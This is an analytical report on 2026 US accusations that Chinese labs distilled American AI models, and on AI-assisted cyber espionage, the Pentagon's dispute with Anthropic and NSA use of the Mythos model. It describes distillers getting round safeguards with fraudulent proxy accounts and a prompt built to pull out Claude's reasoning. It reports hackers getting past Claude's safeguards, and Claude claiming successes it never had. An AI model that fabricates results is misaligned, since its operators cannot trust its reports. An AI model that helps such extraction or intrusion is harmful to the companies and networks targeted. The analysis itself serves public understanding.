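The earliest evidence concerned OpenAI. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that software uses to send requests to its models. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In a memorandum to the House Select Committee on China, which TechInformed dates to 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written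 code to collect outputs automatically and had disguised their requests by sending them through other companies' routers.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with the first detailed public figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. An exchange is one request and its answer.

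| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
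| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data and infrastructure, with timings that fitted MiniMax's published plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the total. Anthropic says it was already watching MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, it says, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company using Claude for everyday work might also upgrade quickly, but it would be less likely to send huge numbers of similar prompts through false accounts.

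Anthropic did not publish the logs, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them. It had some reason to withhold them, since publishing them would expose customers' data and show distillers how Anthropic had caught them.

### The White House memorandum of April

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, made the accusation official in a memorandum to federal agencies. He wrote that the government had "information indicating" that foreign entities were distilling American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". He described tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide who is making a request. The White House did not answer a request for more details from ASIS International, which published *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*.

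PC Gamer quotes Kratsios as writing that the entities were "principally based in China", which describes where they are but not who controls them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* instead called them "China-backed actors", and the ASIS headline accused China itself.

A House committee report published a week earlier does describe the conduct as "strategically directed". The committee's strongest evidence was about access to American models. It found public software for disguising requests to these models, and other programmers had copied and modified that software about 11,000 times. It also found vendors on the shopping site Taobao who openly resold accounts. This market makes it easy for a company to get around a block. It also suggests that many Chinese users simply want to use Claude, so traffic from a disguised account is not evidence of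 distillation unless the prompts fit a pattern of distillation.

### The July claim about Kimi K3

In July Kratsios was more specific, accusing Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several access methods to avoid detection. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, he did not explain how the government knew that K3 had been distilled from Fable.

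Anthropic had released Fable 5 only weeks earlier. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and giving a model of that size its basic capabilities would take far longer. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers only late in training, to improve particular skills. Distillation normally works this way, so Kratsios could still be right, but his claim could explain only some of K3's capabilities.

Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, the design of the neural network, and not from distillation. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that a joint British and American government test that week found K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than other frontier models. If Moonshot did distil Fable, it had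 not acquired all of Fable's skills.

### The advisory of 8 September

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) and listed the American models each company had targeted. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

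CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Fable 5 was one of 18 American models on Moonshot's list. The agencies therefore repeated Kratsios's claim, but the list does not show how they knew. The article also names Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and another model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 about six months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later work.

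The agencies made more cautious claims about the Chinese government than about the companies. They judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that Beijing had ordered them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* emphasises this distinction. CyberScoop's reporter summarises the agencies' view as "tacitly encouraged but not directed", though tacit encouragement goes a little further than awareness.

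The accusation that Beijing was aware is also a modest one. American companies had been making these allegations publicly for more than a year, and US Commerce Department officials had raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. Beijing almost certainly knew of the allegations, whether or not it knew what the Chinese companies were doing.

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published much larger figures. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through more than 25,000 accounts. The September figure for Alibaba involved about 3,500 accounts and covered an overlapping period, so adding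 the two could count some exchanges twice.

### What access logs can prove

Logs are good evidence that somebody sent certain requests, because they record the time, account, network address and text of each one. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic linked the Alibaba accounts because they all used one fixed prompt designed to extract Claude's reasoning. Thousands of unrelated customers would be very unlikely to all use the same prompt.

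It is harder to show which company was behind the accounts. Resellers mix traffic from many customers, who could include several developers. Anthropic's evidence that request data matched particular employees is stronger than a shared network address, though an employee could in principle act without instructions. Anthropic also says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, which supports the attribution if those companies reached it independently.

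An American company can tell from its logs which answers it sent to a Chinese developer, but not whether the developer trained on them, used them to test its own model or threw them away. In September Anthropic said Moonshot had secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' questions to Claude over ten days and presented the replies to those customers as Kimi's. Moonshot may have kept those exchanges for training, or may only have wanted to give its customers better answers.

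Some of the missing evidence comes from China. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents. In one paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese papers on how to distil models without detection, many by authors with ties to the PLA or the defence industry. These documents establish that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but they do not confirm Anthropic's counts or show what went into any company's flagship model.

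Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories to use, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. This fits the agencies' September judgement better than it fits the House committee's claim of strategic direction.

### Why the number of exchanges does not settle the gain

In its R1 paper, DeepSeek reports fine-tuning the model on about 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of them on reasoning and the rest on writing, factual questions and similar tasks. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026 would equal almost a fifth of that total. But DeepSeek says its own models generated most of the samples, and Anthropic gave no dates for the exchanges, which may all have taken place after R1 was trained. The comparison shows only that 150,000 exchanges is not a trivial amount of data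 for fine-tuning.

A small number of exchanges with a model can matter a great deal. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. If DeepSeek's own model wrote ten answers to each of 15,000 questions and Claude graded all 150,000, DeepSeek could train its model by rewarding the best answers. Claude's judgement would then shape the model even if DeepSeek didn't train it on any text Claude wrote.

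The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba may have improved Qwen very little, because many of them may have been repetitive, wrong, or about things Qwen could already do. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs a developer obtains and partly on how much computing power it has to train on them. To measure the effect, outsiders would need to compare the same model trained with and without the American answers, and only the developer could run that experiment.

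### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate the gain in months. As ChinaTalk describes it, the institute starts from the 13-month lead that 16 times as much computing power should give American laboratories. It bases this on how AI capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, and it counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months:

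13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months

The research group Epoch AI found an actual gap of about seven months, so the estimate looks plausible. The estimate also implies that distillation is very valuable, because at 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, gaining 6.5 months by distillation is like having four times as many chips.

The estimate assumes that Chinese and American laboratories would progress equally fast with equal computing power. If Chinese engineers are more efficient, their efficiency accounts for part of the 6.5 months. The ChinaTalk article doubts that they are, because American laboratories can run more experiments and probably have the best talent. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main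 reason.

The institute also relies on scarce evidence about how well distillation works, including DeepSeek's own experiments. In one, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on samples prepared for R1, and the trained model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. A similar Qwen model trained only by reinforcement learning solved 47 percent. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model, with full access to the reasoning, into a much smaller one. A company trying to match the best American model can see only part of that model's reasoning, and its own model may already be nearly as capable. A Chinese company may therefore gain less from distilling Claude than the experiment suggests.

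The final figure also depends on how one measures the gap. ChinaTalk adds two months for unreleased American models, which would make the lead nine months. If computing power alone would give a lead of 13 months, distillation and every other advantage of following would together account for only the four-month difference. The institute's 6.5 months is a reasonable guess, but it cannot support the claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development.

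Events in the months after the September accusations came closer to testing these claims. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. According to Anthropic, early evidence suggests that these measures have cut what distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. In late November one person familiar with Zhipu told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). If this is right, Zhipu depended on American outputs to some extent. But the account rests on one unnamed source, and the model's unusual size, about 3 trillion parameters, may also have contributed to the delay. That week Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design let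 it match models roughly three or four times its size.

### Replies from China

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in general terms. The embassy in Washington called the April claim "pure slander", and Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's view that the American allegations had no basis in fact or law. In Chengdu, according to a US official, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. This private position is easier to defend than the public one, because the Chinese research papers show that at least some distillation took place.

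None of the six companies named in the September advisory answered requests for comment. DeepSeek had earlier said that it had trained V3 on ordinary web pages and had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. This is possible, and would explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. But the statement covers only V3 and OpenAI, so it does not answer Anthropic's accusations.

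A fuller reply came in May from scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, whose *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses Washington of double standards. American academics built well-known models on text from OpenAI's systems, and the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged this only after developers found Kimi's name in the software's responses. Cursor's silence was embarrassing, but Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic had not offered Claude to Moonshot.

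The Fudan scholars argue more convincingly that distillation cannot explain everything. Training on another model's answers does not teach developers how to design an efficient network, and DeepSeek's work on this has impressed many engineers. However, the scholars also expect American countermeasures to raise costs late in training and cause a shortage of good synthetic data. If they are right, the outputs of American models have been useful to Chinese developers.

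### What the accusers stood to gain

Western critics have pointed out that American companies trained their own models on other people's work. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books (Fortune, 2026). A contributor to Just Security replies that American courts can deal with copyright infringement but have little power over a Chinese company that uses false accounts. This is a fair point about remedies, but it does not explain why taking a book without permission should be less serious than taking a chatbot's answers.

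Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason for caution. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well the company can defend its lead as it prepares to go public. Chinese developers sell similar services for much less. If buyers and investors believe those developers only copied Claude, Anthropic's expensive research looks more valuable, and Congress has more reason to protect that research. Anthropic could have these motives and still be telling the truth about its logs. Its claims about how much the Chinese companies gained deserve more suspicion, because the logs cannot support them.

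Anthropic also used its February figures to defend export controls, which it already supported. It argued that rapid Chinese progress did not show that the controls had failed, because that progress relied heavily on distillation, which requires advanced chips when done at scale. The claim about chips is only partly right. A developer needs chips to train on another model's answers, but Reuters found that Chinese engineers value distillation because it lets them manage with fewer chips. Distillation might therefore be a reason to guard American models more closely, but not to restrict more chips.

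### What the accusations led to

Nearly everything the accusations led to was an attempt to keep capabilities from rivals. The link to the accusations is easiest to trace for the companies' own measures. Anthropic tightened its checks on new accounts and built systems to recognise the prompts distillers use. It would have had little reason to do this without evidence of distillation. By April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum. In September the agencies went further and recommended secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A company that did this would sometimes give worse answers to innocent customers, who would have no way of finding out.

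The US government threatened more action than it took. The State Department told its diplomats to warn other countries about distilled Chinese models, and a House committee advanced a bill against "AI model theft". In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, were "on the table". But *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House had already held back from blacklisting the company before a meeting between Trump and Xi, to avoid raising tensions with China. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no Chinese developer had been blacklisted over distillation by mid-October. Officials either doubted that the evidence justified sanctions or thought that relations with Beijing mattered more.

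The strongest measure came on 19 November, when a Commerce Department rule began to require licences for overseas data centres that sell Chinese companies large amounts of advanced computing power. The rule was probably not a response to the distillation claims, because it concerns chips, and Washington had begun closing gaps in its chip controls long before the February accusations. Kratsios's other claim about Moonshot, that it may have trained its models on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, would be a more direct reason for the rule.

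The rule may also slow Chinese developers more than the measures against distillation do. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that distillation mainly helps with the later stages of training, so blocking it affects updates to existing models first. A new flagship model needs an enormous initial training run, and some Chinese companies rent chips abroad for this. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

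It is much harder to find anything that the United States acquired because of the accusations. Zhou describes American efforts to strengthen domestic open-weight models so that businesses have an alternative to Chinese ones. But low Chinese prices would be reason enough for these efforts, regardless of how the Chinese companies had trained their models.

Acquisition is clearer on the Chinese side. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train models on its Ascend chips, and Chan expects companies that have already adapted to domestic hardware to have a head start. He thinks the gap with the best American models will widen at first, but that China's AI industry could become harder to cut off. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

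## Attributed cyberattacks and the case for offensive AI

A company that accuses a rival of distillation usually holds most of the evidence. Hackers leave traces in more places, including their victims' networks and the servers they rent, so several investigators can compare what they find. American agencies and companies have used such traces to blame the Chinese state for break-ins at power grids, water utilities and technology companies. In 2026 the threat from foreign hackers became part of the case for letting the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws.

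### How investigators name a culprit

Investigators hardly ever get a confession, so they combine several kinds of clue.

| Clue | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as rented servers and web addresses | Groups often reuse it | Groups also share servers or hijack one another's |
| Tools | Custom software may appear in only one group's operations | Anyone can download common tools, and an impostor can copy rare ones |
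| Targets | One state's interests may explain an odd list of victims | Several states and many criminals want the same data |
| Working hours | Activity may follow one country's office hours and holidays | Neighbouring countries share time zones, and hackers can change shifts |
| Secret intelligence | An informant or an intercepted order can link hackers to an agency | Outsiders cannot check it |

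Several weak clues can make a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is an even chance that a Chinese state group carried out an attack. Such a group would be four times as likely as another attacker to use the servers the investigator found, three times as likely to choose the same targets and twice as likely to work the same hours.

- If the clues are independent, 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, so the odds are 24 to 1, or 96 percent.
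- If an impostor using those servers would also have picked the same targets and kept the same hours, only the servers count. The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

American intelligence agencies attach a confidence level to such judgements. High confidence generally means good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence, and low confidence means it is scanty or doubtful. These levels describe the evidence and are separate from words such as "likely", which the agencies' standards define as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies used "likely" in that sense in their September 2026 distillation advisory, they left at least a one in five chance that Beijing was unaware of the campaigns. Private companies borrow these terms but do not have to follow the definitions.

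Attributing an attack with certainty does not establish its purpose. "State-sponsored" may describe an intelligence officer under orders or a contractor who sells whatever he can steal, and a break-in can leave the same traces whether the aim was spying or sabotage.

### Volt Typhoon and preparation for war

The Volt Typhoon case shows how confidently investigators can judge a hacking group's purpose. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Volt Typhoon had targeted infrastructure operators in Guam, a Pacific island with important American bases, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and other agencies judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself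 to disrupt American infrastructure, and they expected it to do so in a major crisis or war.

The agencies based their judgement largely on the choice of targets. A water utility holds few secrets that a foreign government would want, so espionage is a poor explanation for years of hidden access to one. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

China's national computer virus centre replied in April 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group, and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing to get money from Congress. The agencies do benefit when Congress is worried about Chinese hackers. But Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of four allied countries also blamed China. The allies share intelligence with Washington, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

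Beijing may have wanted this access to slow an American response to a war over Taiwan, to deter the United States from joining one, or both. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the hacks at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, and that American participants had taken the remarks as an admission and a warning about Taiwan. This fits deterrence, but the group had worked hard to stay hidden, and the access could not deter the United States while Washington was unaware of it. Beijing may have prepared for war first and used the access as a threat only after Washington had found it.

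A country can also prepare for a war without having decided to start one. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that American forces had placed code inside Russia's power grid, and few Americans concluded that Washington meant to attack Russia. The public evidence is strong on who was behind Volt Typhoon and fairly strong that the purpose was military. It gives little indication of whether Chinese leaders intend to fight, although American utilities have reason to remove the intruders either way.

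Volt Typhoon and the related Salt Typhoon campaign got into American networks before AI could do much of a hacker's work. Jen Easterly, who ran the US cybersecurity agency CISA at the time, told the *New York Times* that AI makes this old problem more urgent because it could make such groups more capable.

### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic announced the first large-scale case it knew of AI-orchestrated cyber espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September, spent ten days tracing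 it and banned the accounts.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes, or around 5 percent of the total time. These figures leave out the work of building the software that coordinated Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built this software and that building it was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Claude also reported successes it had not had, so some of its work was useless to the hackers.

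#### The evidence against China

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, as The Stack noted, but Anthropic's 13-page report contains no evidence for this. Klein later said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that its targets matched what he thought China's Ministry of State Security would want. He added that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

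The overlap with earlier groups may be the best of these clues, but outsiders cannot assess it without the technical details. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", the traces that other investigators could search for in their own records. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology companies and research laboratories. Those recipients could have checked the attribution, but the public could not. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called the whole account "made up". Easterly credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign, but she too wanted to know how often people had intervened and what ordinary tools could have done without AI.

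Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted the attribution and thought the hackers "did want to be seen", perhaps to show Washington what they could do. She reasoned that a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would have used its own model, because an American company was likely to notice. A simpler explanation is that the hackers used Claude because it was better than the alternatives. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose operations fit Russian state espionage and which also used Claude, although it repeatedly rebuilt its own software to avoid detection.

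A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking. This general denial does not help an outsider decide whether Anthropic was right about GTG-1002.

#### Later evidence

Anthropic's wording became more cautious in a September 2026 report, where it called the campaign the work of a "suspected state-sponsored" group. The change may be only stylistic, since the company did not withdraw the accusation. But it also warned in the report that an attack's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it, because AI lets individuals do what once took a state's resources. That weakens any inference of state backing from its earlier description of GTG-1002 as "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated".

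The September report also includes indicators of compromise, so one of Beaumont's objections does not apply to the newer cases. Anthropic could also cite other people's public reporting on the Russian group, and Microsoft had described one of the group's techniques two months earlier. No comparable public confirmation is known for GTG-1002. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) and the FBI issued an advisory about Chinese government-linked hackers who combine automated and manual work. The advisory makes Anthropic's account more plausible but does not establish who was behind the GTG-1002 campaign.

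#### An accuser with a product to sell

Anthropic, which sells AI for cyber defence, ended its report on GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities the hackers exploited also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It urged security teams to experiment with AI. Daniel Card, a security researcher quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, called the report a "marketing stunt".

The company also had to admit that hackers had got past its safeguards and that its model made things up, which makes its account look less like advertising. Its commercial interest is mostly a reason to doubt how much of the work it credited to Claude, since a frightening AI attack is a reason to buy AI defences whichever country is responsible. It had less to gain from naming China, though it was already campaigning to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

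### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Three months after the GTG-1002 report, the US Defense Department decided that Anthropic, previously a favoured supplier, was itself a threat. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress, that Anthropic claimed in 2024 to be the first AI company with frontier models on classified government networks. In July 2025 the company won one of four Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

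The Pentagon and Anthropic then fell out over how the military could use Claude. Pentagon officials wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable for them, and mass surveillance of Americans, because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that Raytheon does not tell the armed forces how to use its missiles.

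According to Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*, the Pentagon threatened in late February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to cooperate. On 27 February President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The threats look more like bargaining than conclusions about Claude, because it makes little sense to compel a company to supply something one considers dangerous.

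Seventeen former national security officials later made a similar point in a court filing, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Hegseth had signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing the result. The officials called "conclusion first and justification later" a sign of pretext. They also warned that excluding Anthropic could deprive the government of access to Mythos while it was competing with China.

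In August a federal judge in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, but in September the appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the appeals court rejected Anthropic's argument that the government had to find malice. It was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory alter it with updates. The court judged the company largely by what it could do, though it also considered cases in which Claude had refused official requests.

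The Pentagon maintained its position into the autumn. In Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, complains that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those restrictions go well beyond the two exclusions the company describes.

### How the NSA came to use Mythos

Although the NSA is part of the Defense Department, it was using a preview version of Mythos within weeks of the ban, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April. Days earlier, an administration official had said that every agency "except War" wanted Anthropic's models. Another official complained in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the company was using warnings about Mythos as "fear tactics" to win friends in government.

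The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying Claude to the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The contract then under negotiation barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" wording that had caused the Pentagon talks to fail. The NSA wanted the arrangement partly because intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run other companies' latest models, while Mythos could run on the older chips they already had.

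In June the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA and that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations. A headline in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which covers this report, names China and Iran as the targets, but the article says only that Mythos "could be used" against their networks. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) says that Mythos's role in live offensive missions is unconfirmed.

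Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 during the export controls on the model, which lasted from 12 to 30 June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

The fullest account of the adoption is a *New York Times* article of August 2026, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). It describes the NSA's use of Mythos as "experimental". The agency was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One former official thought stopping this work would be "unilateral disarmament". Another said "panic set in" when the Pentagon realised it had banned what might be the most powerful cyberweapon yet.

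The Pentagon meanwhile kept removing Claude from its other systems. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the removal was nearly complete.

### Chinese intentions or the model's abilities?

The sequence of events suggests that Mythos's abilities mattered more than any new judgement about China. IANS's *NSA nominee urges speed, integration in US cyber defence* reports that in January 2026 Joshua Rudd, then the nominee to run the NSA, told senators that China was the agency's most significant challenge. The Pentagon still cut Anthropic off a month later. No public assessment of Chinese intentions became markedly more alarming between February and April. But in April Anthropic announced Mythos, which could find flaws other models missed, and officials were unwilling to lose it even though they had been willing to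 lose Claude.

The reasons that officials and others gave for using Mythos depend on China to different degrees.

| Reason given | Does it require a judgement about Chinese intentions? |
|---|---|
| It finds flaws in American military systems so that engineers can fix them | Hardly; any capable attacker would exploit them |
| It runs on chips the agencies already have | No |
| It may find ways into hostile networks | Partly; China is one of four countries named |
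| Giving it up would be "unilateral disarmament" | Yes; it assumes that rivals are armed and will stay so |
| Adversaries will build AI attack tools whatever the NSA does | Yes, and it treats those intentions as fixed |

24 Канал's *АНБ застосовує нову ШІ-модель Mythos проти Ірану та Китаю* attributes the claim about adversaries to a person who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Even if the claim is true, it means only that American restraint would not stop adversaries. The NSA would still have to show that having its own attack tools makes the United States safer.

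Government testing gave the NSA a better reason to want the model than Anthropic's advertising did, but accounts of the tests differ. Senator Mark Warner said Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official made a more modest claim in The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*, saying that Mythos had found certain flaws within hours but could not necessarily have exploited them in that time. Even the official's version gives the NSA a good reason to keep testing, regardless of what any foreign government wants.

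#### How close was China?

The *New York Times* wrote in August that China "may be months away" from formidable and cheaper versions of Mythos, but the article cites no test of a Chinese model to support this forecast of capability. The American experts' estimate of a gap of six months or less covers the most advanced models generally, and a country can be further behind in one skill. Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tasks in a July test suggest that China was further behind in that area, but the test covered only one released model, and a Chinese laboratory could have had a better one in private.

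If China had no equivalent to Mythos in August, the United States would have given up a lead by giving it up. "Disarmament" is the wrong word for that, unless one counts conventional hacking, which had already got Volt Typhoon into American networks. The former official may have meant that China already had capable hackers and the United States would have been refusing its own hackers a better tool.

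### Repairing flaws or keeping them

The defensive case for Mythos is strong. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without it. Michael, though hostile to Anthropic, called the model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch such weaknesses.

Many security flaws are in commercial software that both Americans and Chinese use. The NSA can report such a flaw to the manufacturer, who repairs it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it against foreign networks while American ones remain exposed. Officials from several agencies have weighed such cases together since before Mythos.

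The forecast that China would soon have its own Mythos strengthens the case for repairing software flaws rather than keeping them secret. Suppose the NSA finds 100 flaws in shared software, and that in the next year China would find 5 of them without a comparable model but 60 with one. Keeping all 100 secret would leave Americans exposed to 5 flaws in the first case and 60 in the second, where the other 40 might not stay secret for long either. Officials who cite China's progress as a reason for offensive use need to explain why they would not repair more flaws instead.

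#### The case for offence

Former NSA directors make a different argument for offence. In 2008 the agency found 1,500 pieces of Russian malware on a classified Defense Department network. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA then, recalls in Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026) that the defense secretary told him the following Monday to set up what became US Cyber Command. This links an attributed intrusion to the acquisition of a capability much more directly than anything known about Mythos. Alexander thought that a country as exposed as the United States, "a big glass house", could deter attacks only by being able to strike back.

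Another former director, Mike Rogers, said on the same panel that the United States had failed to achieve deterrence in cyberspace. By then Cyber Command had existed for more than 15 years, and Volt Typhoon had been inside some American networks for at least five of those years. Advocates of offence can reply that Washington had the tools but was too reluctant to use them. Several of the directors also thought that Washington had never properly defined what deterrence in cyberspace would mean, and Mythos could not solve either problem.

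The United States has other reasons to break into foreign networks. Washington could learn more about Chinese intentions by spying than by reading doctrine texts, and in a war the armed forces might want to disable an opponent's systems. These are ordinary tasks for the NSA and Cyber Command, and a better tool would help with them even if Chinese policy became friendlier.

### The view from Beijing

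Reports that the NSA was trying Mythos against Chinese networks gave Chinese officials evidence for their fear that Washington would turn it into a weapon.

China could judge these reports by the standard that American agencies applied to Volt Typhoon. The agencies inferred that the group was preparing for sabotage mainly because it had entered utilities with few secrets to steal. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA was testing Mythos on "highly protected foreign networks", where governments keep their secrets, so by this standard espionage is the more likely purpose. But military command networks are also highly protected, and access to one would be useful on the first day of a war. If Chinese investigators found the NSA in such a network, they could cite the agencies' reading of Volt Typhoon as a precedent for inferring that the NSA was preparing for sabotage.

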